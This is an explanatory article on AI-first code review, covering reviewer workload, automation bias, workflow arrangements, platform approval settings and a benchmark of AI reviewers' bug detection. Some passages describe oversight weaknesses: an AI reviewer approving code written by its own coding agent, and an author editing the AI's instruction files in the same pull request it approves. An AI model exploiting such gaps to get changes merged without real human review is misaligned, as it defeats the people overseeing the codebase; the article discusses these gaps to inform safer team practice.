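# Code review by AI first and humans second: effects on workload and oversight

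## What code review does, and what changes when an AI goes first

In code review, someone other than the submitter reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. On platforms such as GitHub, people propose changes through a pull request (PR), a set of changes with a title, a description and a page for discussion. The person who submits a PR is its author and is responsible for it, even if another person or an AI wrote the code. Merging a PR means accepting it into the shared codebase.

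For most of the history of code review, a colleague read the change. Many teams now have an AI system review it first, and a colleague then decides whether to approve it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. The AI review is meant to deal with the easy problems, so that the human has less to do and can pay more attention to the rest. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what human reviewers were doing before the AI was introduced.

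### One small change, reviewed two ways

Suppose an online shop issues discount codes marked "valid until 31 March", and customers complain that the codes stop working a day early. A developer finds that the cause is a comparison that accepts dates before the expiry date but not the date itself. The developer corrects the comparison and adds a test, changing a dozen lines in two files.

Without AI, the author puts the change on a branch (a separate line of development) and opens a PR that links to the complaint. Automatic checks build the program and run its tests. The author, a manager or a tool picks a reviewer, who reads the old and new lines side by side. The reviewer happens to remember that the shop's servers use universal time, so a code marked 31 March will still expire at 5 p.m. that day in California, and asks in a comment whether that is intended. The author changes the program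 to use the customer's own time zone and updates the PR. The reviewer reads the new lines and approves them, and the author merges the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) says that a review can end in approval, rejection, or a request for revisions that starts another round.

When an AI reviews first, the author opens the same PR and the AI system posts three comments within minutes. The first points out that the checkout page has its own copy of the faulty comparison, which the author has not changed. The second warns that the program will crash on a code without an expiry date. This is a false positive, a report of a problem that doesn't exist, because the shop's database rejects codes without a date. The third suggests a clearer name for a variable. The author fixes the checkout page, renames the variable, spends some minutes confirming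 that the crash cannot happen, and dismisses the warning with a short reply. The human reviewer starts only after this.

The human reviewer gets a better change, since the checkout page now works, but has more to read. The reviewer must also now decide whether to trust the author's dismissal of the crash warning or check the database. None of the AI's comments mentions time zones. The reviewer may think of them anyway, or may assume the dates are correct because the AI didn't flag a problem.

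### What the reading is for

Most people would say the point of review is to catch defects like the time-zone problem, and developers partly agree. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing. Finding defects came first for 44% of them, and improving the code (making it more readable and consistent, removing dead lines) came first for 39%. Lower-ranked reasons included finding better solutions, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership so that more than one person knows each part of the codebase.

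When the two researchers sorted 570 review comments by subject, however, they found that 29% proposed improvements and only 14% concerned defects. Most of those defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five comments in total dealt with security. The sample is small and comes from one company in 2012, though Kamalı and colleagues cite another count at Microsoft that found 15% of comments concerned defects. Human review was never very good at catching bugs, which matters when comparing it with AI review.

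Review also establishes who is responsible for a change, because an approval adds a second person's name to it. The managers in the Microsoft study wanted review partly so that nobody could alter the code in secret. Some organisations require a human reviewer for this reason, while a few companies have dropped human review altogether.

An AI comment can serve some of these purposes as directly as a colleague's. If it points to a real bug, the author can fix the bug. If it proposes a tidier or quite different solution, the author can adopt it and may learn something from the explanation. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction when they built a benchmark for AI reviewers. They tested bug-finding, as the more objective part of review, and left the subjective and domain-specific parts to people.

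Team awareness is harder to hand over because it depends on what people know. Having a program read the discount codes doesn't help any colleague understand them, and a program can't be held accountable for a merge. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 62% agreed that their review exchanges now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. 43% agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to show which view is more common. Both questions covered the time since developers began writing code with AI, so AI reviewers can be only part of the cause.

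### From inspection meetings to AI agents

The first formal method of code review aimed only to find errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams at IBM inspected a program in a meeting of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Everyone studied the material beforehand, and at the meeting one participant talked the others through every piece of logic while they looked for errors. The moderator recorded each error but didn't let the group stop to solve it. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. In one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, out of a total of 46 found by the end of six months' use. A full inspection of systems code took 90 to 100 person-hours.

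Later research undercut the case for holding a review meeting. As Kamalı and colleagues recount, a 1990s study by Votta found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not meet, reviewed changes by e-mail. Google built an internal review tool in 2006, GitHub opened in 2008, and one or two colleagues came to do reviews at their own desks, when it suited them. The Google case study *Modern Code Review* described this lightweight, tool-based form as the norm in both open-source and industrial work.

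Code review was first automated with static analysis, programs that examine code without running it and look for known bad patterns. The software company VMware had what amounted to an AI-first process in 2013. *Reducing Human Effort and Improving Quality in Peer Code Reviews* (Balachandran, 2013) presented Review Bot, which fed the output of three static-analysis tools into the company's review system as if a colleague had written it. The programmer submitting a change named the bot as the first reviewer, acted on the comments that seemed right, dropped the others, let the bot check the new version, and only then replaced it with human reviewers. Dealing with style and common defect patterns first was supposed to leave the human reviewers more attention for the logic.

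Balachandran tried the bot on 34 changes that human reviewers had already approved. It produced 6,252 comments, about 184 per change, most of them on style and coding standards. Seven developers judged roughly 1,000 of the comments and agreed to fix 93%, so the bot did find problems that reviewers had let through. But the experiment didn't measure reviewers' time. Balachandran inferred the saving of human effort in the paper's title from the fact that a machine can make these checks, and didn't test whether anyone would otherwise have spent time on them.

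The tools that followed Review Bot were neural networks that learned to write comments from past reviews, and then large language models, which can comment on any change without a list of patterns. The AI reviewers of 2026 are agents that receive the whole repository along with the change and decide step by step which files to open and what to search for. This is how the AI in the discount-code example could find the second copy of the comparison. These agents still read code more than they run it. Yang and colleagues found that the strongest model in their benchmark, Claude Opus 5, executed code in 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching.

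The expected benefit of automating code review has hardly changed since 2013. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues expected automating lower-level review to make room for a "much richer higher-level review".

### What makes up the reviewer's burden

Reviewer burden is the time and mental effort that human reviewers put into code review. The median respondent in the same survey spent six to ten hours a week on it. An AI first pass affects some parts of that work differently from others, so it helps to consider them separately.

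Reviewers have to read the change, which takes more work the larger it is, and 47% of respondents encountered PRs that were too large at least half the time. Reviewers also have to work out why the author made the change, what it should do and what else depends on it, and often this isn't clear from the code. In the older Microsoft study, a tester told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the code took most of the reviewing time, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer. Reviewers went to talk to the author in person between 20% and 40% of the time. The work of understanding intent may be growing. In the 2026 survey, 56% of developers agreed that they now spend more effort making sure that a PR addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

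The next step is writing comments, which is the part of review that an AI most clearly takes over. The human reviewer then has to check the AI's comments. Reviewers already did some of this when a colleague had reviewed first, but an AI comments on nearly everything. Of the developers who had encountered AI comments on PRs they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. One interviewee declined to run an AI on other people's PRs, reasoning that whoever starts the review becomes responsible for verifying everything in it.

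The last part is further rounds of review, each of which brings the reviewer back to a change they have partly forgotten. An AI first pass can save a round if the author deals with its comments before the human begins, as happened with the checkout page. It can also add rounds. One reviewer in the interviews described how they tried to coach an author's AI through a fix in review comments, while the author merely passed messages along, and how the AI failed in the end.

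The AI takes over much of the comment-writing and some of the reading, but reviewers also have to check its output. It can summarise a change and guess at its purpose, and 79% of those who described their own use of AI in review used it to understand PRs. But if the author never explained why the change exists, the reviewer still has to find out whether the AI guessed correctly. Besides these changes to the work on each PR, AI-written code has increased the number of PRs.

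### Automation bias, complacency and rubber-stamping

The reviewer who assumed the time zones were handled correctly because the AI hadn't mentioned them made a mistake that human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had described long before language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and said it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called the opposite fault "disuse", in which people neglect a system, often because it has raised too many false alarms. They used "abuse" for a third fault, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator.

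Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, which in the shop's case would be a reviewer insisting on a guard against the impossible crash. Missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission, which would be overlooking the time zone. Automation complacency is the habit of checking too little because you assume the system is reliable, which makes errors of omission likely.

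Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Code reviewers are often in this position because most of them also write their own code. In the 2026 survey, 28% of developers said that review affected their other duties at least half the time. The experiments involved other kinds of work, so they give a reason to expect complacency in code review but do not measure how much there is.

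Rubber-stamping, or approving a change without examining it, also happens in reviews without AI. Developers call the typical case the "LGTM smell", after the reply "looks good to me". Kamalı and colleagues trace it to missing descriptions, which confuse reviewers, and to reviewers who are too busy to read the code but cannot refuse the request. They cite a study of five large projects by Gon and colleagues, in which 64.7% of pull requests went through review without a comment. Many of those changes may have been fine, and a missing comment does not prove that nobody read the code, but the reviews without comments showed the smell 3.5 times as often as the others.

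An AI first pass could make rubber-stamping easier to excuse, because the AI has already reviewed the change. Automation bias is a different problem, and can affect even a reviewer who reads every line.

### Work removed, moved or left undone

When a reviewer spends less time on a PR after an AI has gone over it, any of three things may have happened.

The AI may have eliminated this work. It pointed to the second copy of the comparison, and the author corrected it, so no human had to search for it.

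The work may have moved to someone else. The author spent minutes on a crash that could not happen, and if the reviewer then looked at the database too, two people spent time on one false positive. Work can also move to whoever maintains the code next year. People who study software bots have seen this before. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots* warns that many systems meant to serve their users "ultimately add new burdens".

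Or nobody did it. The reviewer saw that the AI had raised nothing further about the dates, and approved.

A team that measures only the reviewer's time will count all three as savings. It can find work that has moved to someone else by asking the author. Work that nobody did is harder to spot, because the record has few human comments and a quick approval, just as it would if the AI had made the work unnecessary. In the shop's case, the difference would become visible at 5 p.m. California time on 31 March.

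## Choosing where the AI review enters the process

In the discount-code example, the AI posted its comments on the pull request after the author submitted it and before the reviewer opened it. A team can run the same AI review at other points in the process. The author can run it privately before submitting, or the reviewer can run it while reading. The team can also hide the comments until the reviewer has finished, or use the AI's verdict to decide whether a human looks at the change at all. The AI may find the same problems in each case, but the timing affects who has to deal with them.

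| Arrangement | Who reads the AI's comments | Who checks them | Who fixes the code | What the reviewer sees on opening the PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pre-review | The author | The author | The author, before submitting | The corrected change, with no AI comments |
| Public comments first | The author, the reviewer and anyone else who opens the PR | The author, and often the reviewer again | The author, ideally before the reviewer starts | The change, the AI's overview and comments, and the author's replies |
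| On demand | The reviewer | The reviewer | The author, once the reviewer has passed the problems on | The change as the author submitted it |
| Comments held back | The reviewer after finishing, then the author | The reviewer | The author, in a later round | The change as the author submitted it |
| AI verdict decides | The author, and a reviewer only if the change reaches one | Mostly the author | The author | Nothing, if the AI's verdict is enough; otherwise the change and the AI's review |

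### The author runs the AI in private

Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can review a change in the author's editor before anyone else sees it. According to GitHub's documentation, the comments appear beside the code, and the author applies or discards them one at a time. Developers tend to rate this kind of pre-review highly. The author knows the change best and can usually tell quickly whether a comment is right, and the reviewer never has to see the problems the author fixes at this stage.

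GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* reports on interviews with developers about how they review. Those who ran Copilot before opening a pull request cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by roughly a third, because they had already dealt with trivial points such as missing tests. This figure comes from the company that sells Copilot, and the article doesn't explain how many developers it covers or how the back-and-forth was measured.

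The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the author ran the AI or which warnings they discarded, and an author in a hurry can dismiss a correct one. One way to address this is to open the PR as a draft, which marks it as unfinished. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) introduced a setting that runs the AI on drafts, so authors can work through its comments before human review and still leave a record on the PR.

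Other platforms have chosen different defaults. Atlassian's *Trigger a code review* lists three options for its AI reviewer: only when the author starts it (the default), once on every new PR, or on every commit. GitLab's *Code Review Flow* describes automatic reviews that skip drafts and begin only when the author marks the change as ready, which is also when colleagues may start reading it.

### The AI comments in public before the reviewer starts

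A public AI review doesn't depend on the author's diligence, and it leaves a record of what the AI raised and how the author answered. It also lets people do other work while they wait. In *The executive's guide*, Bauer (2025) collected accounts from engineering teams for GitHub. One developer described requesting a Copilot review if no colleague had already requested one, working on something else, and then coming back to read the comments.

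Since September 2026, every Copilot review has included an "approval assessment" in its overview comment, which indicates whether Copilot considers the change ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) presents this as something for people to weigh alongside the detailed comments, but a reviewer who opens the PR can read the assessment before looking at any code. Bauer had warned a year earlier that people may take an AI review with few comments as proof that the whole change is sound, and an explicit "ready to approve" probably makes this mistake easier to make.

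Public comments also take up more people's time, and some are repeated. According to GitHub, Copilot may repeat a dismissed comment on a new version of a change, and it doesn't receive replies to its comments. The author in the shop might explain that the database rejects codes without a date and still get the crash warning after the next edit. GitLab's AI reviewer, Duo, does receive replies in its own threads and drops a point once the author has explained it. But if the author closes the thread without replying, GitLab still lists the finding as outstanding in the next summary.

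Some teams don't allow a merge until someone has marked every comment thread as resolved. Microsoft's *Catching issues early and automating reviews with Copilot*, a training course, suggests this rule to encourage developers to read Copilot's feedback. The rule makes the AI harder to ignore, but somebody has to deal with each false positive before the change can go in. GitLab's *MR Code review*, a feature request from February 2026, proposes that only unresolved human discussions should block a merge.

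Teams don't always choose this arrangement. When GitHub released its Code Quality product in July 2026, switching it on also made Copilot a reviewer of every pull request to a repository's main branch. GitHub reversed this less than three weeks later, after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their own choice (GitHub, 2026). GitLab, by contrast, now turns on automatic reviews by default for many new customers.

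### The reviewer calls on the AI: the WirelessCar experiment

In the on-demand arrangement, the reviewer reads the change as usual and asks the AI when something is unclear, so nobody has to read comments they didn't ask for. But the reviewer has to know what to ask. For example, a reviewer who never thinks about time zones won't ask about them.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared upfront and on-demand AI reviews at WirelessCar, a Swedish connected-car services company. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's PRs, which were of similar, moderate size and came from different repositories. For one PR, the tool produced a summary and a list of possible problems before the developer started, and then answered follow-up questions. For the other, the tool only answered questions. The researchers varied which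 PR was reviewed in which way. Four of the developers were on the team that owned the code, and six were from other teams.

The tool was a chat page running OpenAI's o4-mini. It could search the change, the rest of the source code, and the ticket that described what the change was for. The researchers watched each session, encouraged the developers to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards.

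The developers generally preferred to get the review upfront, although the paper gives no count and one participant was "50/50". They liked the upfront summary for large changes and unfamiliar code, and several thought it would help newcomers to a team. But some would rather have had the AI on demand for code they had worked in a lot.

Preferences also depended on the stakes. One developer would let the AI do most of the work on a small, risk-free change, while people who wanted full control of the review leaned towards asking their own questions. Another worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else while concentrating on them. A third expected the biggest effect on colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it.

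These are the opinions of ten volunteers at one company. The researchers didn't time the reviews or count the defects that people found, so the experiment can't show which arrangement produces better or faster reviews. The comparison also favoured the upfront version in one respect. Many of the volunteers most liked its summary of the whole change, but the researchers encouraged people using the on-demand version to ask specific questions rather than request such a summary.

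The experiment also didn't test public comments. Only the reviewer saw the AI's review, and the author hadn't fixed anything in response to it. Even so, the reviewers' preferences point to a difficulty in setting up a process. Reviewers most want the AI's account of a change when they don't know the code, which is also when they are least able to notice errors in it. An upfront summary seems reasonable for helping such a reviewer navigate the code, but it's a poor reason to let them approve the change alone.

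### The same three comments in two arrangements

The shop's discount-code change shows how the work moves between people. The AI makes the same three comments as before. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to fix the checkout page, 2 minutes to rename the variable and 10 minutes to confirm that a code without a date can't cause a crash.

If the author runs the AI in private, they do all three jobs and spend 27 minutes. The reviewer spends no time on the AI's comments and receives a change that already includes the checkout page.

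If the reviewer asks the AI for problems while reading, the reviewer has to investigate the crash, which takes 10 minutes or more if they don't know the database well. Writing up the other two points takes another 3 minutes. The author spends 17 minutes on the fixes. The reviewer then has to remember what the change was about and read the new lines, which might take 10 minutes. The total is at least 40 minutes, 23 for the reviewer and 17 for the author, and the code ends up the same.

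The extra round could take up more than the 10 minutes. One developer told Aðalsteinsson and colleagues that even a three-minute interruption means "20 minutes of lost time".

Private pre-review doesn't always save work. If all three comments had been false, the on-demand arrangement would have made no work for the author, because the reviewer would have dropped them. A private review also leaves no record, so a reviewer who wonders on their own about codes without a date will check the database again. The author can prevent this with one sentence in the PR's description.

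### The AI's comments stay hidden until the reviewer has finished

One participant at WirelessCar suggested doing the human review first and then asking the AI whether there were any further issues. The reviewer then judges the whole change without knowing where the AI found problems. Some experimental evidence supports this order, since reviewers who see highlighted lines can overlook problems elsewhere.

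Running the AI review after the human review saves the reviewer very little work. They still read everything and write comments that the AI could have written, and then they have to check the AI's comments as well. The author hears about the AI's findings, such as a problem with the checkout page, last, when everyone thought the review was nearly over. This order therefore suits changes where a missed defect would have serious consequences, but is much less suitable for a team whose main problem is overloaded reviewers.

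On GitHub, a team can put the human review first by requesting Copilot's review after the human has submitted theirs. This needs no special feature, because Copilot reviews a PR only on request unless someone has made its reviews automatic.

Teams can also use the AI twice, with a quick review early on and a thorough one at the end. GitHub now sells its reviewer in three tiers, and Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces the company's figures from November 2026. The cheapest tier, Lite, has a median cost of $0.19 per review and takes about four minutes, and GitHub recommends it for frequent use while the author is still working. The most thorough tier, Max, costs $7.90 and takes about 12 minutes, and GitHub recommends it as a final pass before merging important changes. Max leaves about two findings per review, compared with 1.24 for Lite, so a late thorough review also gives people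 more to read just before the merge.

### The AI's verdict decides whether a human looks

All the arrangements so far have a human review every change. The largest possible saving in reviewers' work comes from letting some changes skip human review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this while leaving the decision to a person, called the "Review Responsible".

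In their process, the AI reviews every change and suggests improvements. The author, not the AI, makes the changes so that a person remains accountable for the code. The AI then reviews the new version, and this repeats until it has nothing more to suggest or reaches a limit that the organisation has set. The Review Responsible then decides whether the AI's review is sufficient, given how critical or complex the change is. If it is, the team merges the change. Otherwise human reviewers examine it, and if they require more changes, the process starts again.

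Cihan and colleagues rejected full automation after testing two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on short Python programs. Their main set contained 492 AI-written solutions to programming exercises, of which 234 passed all their tests and 258 did not. Each model classified every solution as correct or incorrect and supplied a corrected version where needed. When given a description of the exercise, GPT-4o classified 68.5% of the solutions correctly and Gemini 63.9%, compared with the 52% that would result from labelling every solution incorrect.

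The models' corrections were similarly unreliable. GPT-4o repaired 67.8% of the faulty programs but broke 10.4% of the working ones. Gemini broke about 24% of the working ones when it had no description. GPT-4o also rejected more than half of 164 correct reference solutions, even when it had the descriptions.

These percentages have little bearing on a decision made in late 2026, because both models are old and a short exercise has no surrounding codebase where a second copy of a comparison could go unnoticed. Current AI reviewers still miss things, since GitHub estimates that its Max tier finds 67% of the real issues in a change. The researchers also wanted to keep people involved because they thought full automation would neglect shared knowledge and ownership of the code, and better models don't remove that objection.

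The Review Responsible is a sensible idea, but nobody in the study tried it with a team. This person has to understand a change to some extent to judge how critical it is, and the proposal doesn't specify how much they should read. If they read the change properly, they have already done much of a review, but if they rely on the AI's summary, they more or less let the AI decide how critical the change is.

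A milder version lets the AI decide when a human reviews a PR, but not whether one does. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, explored a machine check that a PR would have to pass before its author could ask for human review. Cate, a software engineer and manager, had the AI model Claude turn 4,176 review comments and summaries from one open-source team into 57 checks, then apply them to about 500 PRs that the team had recently merged. More than half of the PRs would have failed at least one check. The checks found roughly 700 problems, 71% of which no human or AI reviewer had raised.

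The missed problems seem to have caused few bugs, which weakens the case for the machine check. Claude could trace what later happened to the code in 345 of them, and a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code in the same PRs. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and covered only bugs, so it would have missed slower damage such as code that becomes harder to change. AI agents also simulated some of the checks instead of running them. Still, Cate's team would have had to send back every second change, and the results suggest that a strict check can give authors a lot of extra work while preventing few bugs.

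### What the platforms let an AI verdict do

An AI reviewer's verdict on a PR can serve only as a comment, block the merge, or count as one of the approvals that a team requires before merging. The main platforms currently differ in which of these effects they allow.

On GitHub, Copilot only comments by default. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count the same as a colleague's, though this feature is still in public preview. An enterprise can forbid these approvals everywhere or leave the decision to its organisations and repositories, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths. If the author adds new commits after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses and someone has to request another review. About a year before introducing the feature, GitHub had described the pull request as a promise that nothing ships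 "until a person is willing to own it". With this setting on, a person may still merge the change, but no second person needs to have read it.

GitLab does almost the opposite. Duo can approve a change when it finds nothing to comment on, but GitLab doesn't count that approval towards the required number. When Duo does find something, it can request changes, which blocks the merge on projects where a colleague's request would. The block lasts until Duo approves a later version or a user overrides it. This feature is in beta and projects have to turn it on. In an earlier design proposal, *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, GitLab considered letting teams count or even require Duo's approval, and recommended a purely advisory role for regulated organisations.

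Atlassian keeps to the older rule for its reviewer, Rovo Dev, which never approves a change. A human has to give the final approval.

The difference between GitHub and GitLab matters because AI reviewers make two kinds of mistake. If the AI can block a merge, a false positive holds up a good change until someone overrides it, which is annoying but easy to notice. If the AI's approval counts toward merging, a defect it misses can go straight into the shared codebase. A team that is unsure how far to trust its AI reviewer is safer letting it block changes than letting it approve them.

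If a developer asks Copilot to write a PR, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval and requires one from someone else. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to review PRs that its own coding agent wrote, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). A team that turns on counted approvals should therefore check whether Copilot can be that other approver before relying on the rule.

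Teams write instructions for the AI, such as which standards to apply and which odd-looking patterns are intentional. Copilot takes these from the author's branch, not from the shared codebase, so that people can try out new instructions before merging them. This becomes a problem once Copilot's approval counts, because an author can change the instructions in the same PR that Copilot is about to review. Administrators can guard against this by leaving the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

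## What the AI reviewer catches, what it misses, and which changes need a human

A team that lets an AI's approval count towards merging assumes that the AI finds most of the bugs that matter. How safe this is depends on how many bugs the AI misses and whether the team can tell beforehand which changes are likely to contain them.

### A benchmark made of known bugs

CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 1,800 review tasks. Each task pairs a human-confirmed bug with the pull request that introduced it. Of the tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source GitHub repositories and 800 come from two very large private repositories at one company.

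Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging. The other half use bugs that people found only after the merge. To find the PR that introduced one of these later bugs, the researchers looked up which PR had last changed the lines that were later fixed. This method can pick out a PR that didn't cause the bug, such as one that only rearranged the code, so they used an AI model to screen out bad matches. They then checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

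In each task, the AI receives the PR's title, description and changed lines, and the repository as it stood at the time, with all later history removed. Nobody tells it there is a bug. It lists its findings, starting with the most severe, and three AI judges vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, the judges' votes agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' labels.

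The score is recall@k, the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the AI's top k comments. A recall@5 of 70% means someone who read only the first five comments would see the bug in 70 of 100 tasks.

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared the AI's comments with what human reviewers had written about the same change. Many scored similarity of wording. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* that this overlooks whether the AI detects defects. Comparing meaning is also flawed, because an AI gets no credit for finding a bug the human missed, and human comments are often trivial. When Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) reviewed 739 human comments for *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, they had to discard 292 that didn't clearly recommend any improvement, including some that just said thanks.

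Benchmarks of known bugs are a better measure, but they can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, which may well be the hardest to find.

### How many bugs the agents find

Claude Opus 5, the strongest agent that Yang and colleagues tested, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs within its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, which represented the state of the art in February 2026, found 47.7%, so the figure rose 24 percentage points in about five months. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

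Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found afterwards. The second figure is arguably more encouraging for a team that already reviews its code, because those bugs had all reached the shared codebase. But a bug counted as found if any of the top five comments identified it. The code's author would still have had to read that comment, believe it and fix the bug.

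Between them, humans and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs. Using this figure for combined review assumes that people find the same bugs whether or not they see the AI's comments, which the benchmark didn't test.

Performance was much worse on the company's private code, where it dropped by "up to 25.5%". The paper doesn't specify whether this is a drop in percentage points or a relative decrease. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper's tables show that the improvements it reports with a percent sign are differences in points. The paper also doesn't specify which agent had the largest drop. If it was Opus 5, its recall on private code was about 46% (for a drop in points) or 54% (for a relative decrease). An agent that finds nearly three quarters of the bugs in a popular open-source project may therefore find only around half of those in a company's own code.

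Part of the reason is that 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private repositories. According to the researchers, this difference accounts for only a fifth of the drop. Private code may also depend more on specialist knowledge missing from models' training data, while popular open-source projects are probably well represented there. The comparison included just two private repositories from one company, so it's hard to say how typical the drop is.

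### Where the agents fail

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out which bugs the agents tended to miss. The model estimates how each feature of a task relates to the chance of detection, holding the other features constant. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves these to 3.5 to 3, a chance of about 54%.

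The table applies the main results to a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 70% chance of finding.

| What is different | Odds ratio | New chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The changed lines alone don't reveal the bug | 0.38 | 47% |
| The bug makes the software harder to use, instead of making it do the wrong thing | 0.45 | 51% |
| The PR fixes an earlier bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 55% |
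| The bug is of low or medium severity, instead of high or critical | 0.52 | 55% |
| The PR is larger by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 | 58% |
| The PR includes one more kind of change, such as configuration as well as code | 0.80 | 65% |

These are associations in past data, so splitting a large PR in two won't necessarily raise the AI's chances by the amount in the table. Programming language made no clear difference, and neither did repository size once the researchers accounted for the size of the change.

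The result for bug fixes is a little surprising, since they are often short. The researchers suggest that the agent focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. Visibility matters because a reversed comparison is wrong whatever the rest of the program does, while the correctness of a call to another function can depend on what that function returns, how an outside library behaves, or what the company has promised its customers.

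When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models, the agent opened that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. So in many cases the agent read the faulty code and either did not flag it or flagged something else.

For example, in a bug from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the PR's description and a code comment both explained what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition didn't do it. All the models endorsed the faulty condition because they took the author's explanation as evidence of how the code behaved. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

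Running the code is one way to avoid this, since a program's output doesn't depend on what its author believed. Opus 5 found a few bugs this way that other models missed. In one task, it installed the development tools and showed that a file was missing from the finished program. But agents seldom run the code they review.

A clear description tells the reviewer what a change is meant to do, which they need to know, but it can also persuade an AI that the code already does it. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, but they are more likely to avoid it if they know from experience how the software behaves.

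### What a high recall leaves out

An AI could raise its recall by reporting every possible bug. Scoring only the top five comments partly discourages this, but CRBugBench doesn't measure how many comments are false positives. Opus 5 left about six comments per review, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them describes the known bug. The others could be real problems, trivia or mistakes. Every task contains a bug, so the results also don't measure how often an agent flags a correct change.

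Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that asked AI reviewers for more comprehensive findings, ranked by severity. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall@5 by 5.3 points at a similar cost. With Opus 5, the same prompt increased the number of comments someone has to read from about six to ten, while recall@5 fell slightly. Jin and Chen (2026) warn in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more and report errors that don't exist. A team that tries a more demanding prompt should therefore count false positives too.

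Most of what human reviewers write isn't about bugs, and a study by Crupi and colleagues gives some idea of how an AI does on the rest. They took 447 comments in which human reviewers had recommended an improvement to open-source Java or Python code, had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review the same files, and compared its reviews with the human comments by hand. It made the same recommendation in 10% of cases, or 23% counting partial matches, where it identified the same problem but was vague about it or proposed a different solution.

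ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that did not match any human reviewer's comment. The researchers were able to judge 269 of these and found that 43% were meaningful, 25% were not, and 32% were too generic to act on. One meaningful comment pointed out a bug that the human reviewers of Certbot, a tool for managing website security certificates, had missed. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names separately but saved the second over the first. A less helpful comment incorrectly described a function as already having a certain marking.

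ChatGPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and it saw only one changed file at a time. Showing it more of the project lowered the share of matches to 4%. Agents that search a repository themselves handle context differently, so the 10% figure can't be assumed to apply to current AI reviewers.

The older study's result is also closer to the 79.6% in CRBugBench than it looks, because Yang and colleagues included only bugs, while 266 of the 447 comments in the older study concerned refactoring, which means improving how code is organised or written without changing what it does. An agent could find four out of five bugs and still never suggest the clearer name or simpler structure that a colleague would. Some evidence suggests that this difference persists with newer models. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were relatively better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain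 (odds ratio 2.7), but relatively worse at catching severe bugs.

Recall also doesn't measure whether a change should be made at all. Suppose the online shop plans to replace its whole discount system next month. An AI can review every line of the expiry-date fix correctly and still won't mention that the fix will soon be pointless, unless somebody has written the plan down where the AI can find it. A colleague who was at the planning meeting would ask straight away whether the fix was still worth making.

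### When an AI reviews code that an AI wrote

In a survey by LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire (Kerner, 2026, in VentureBeat).

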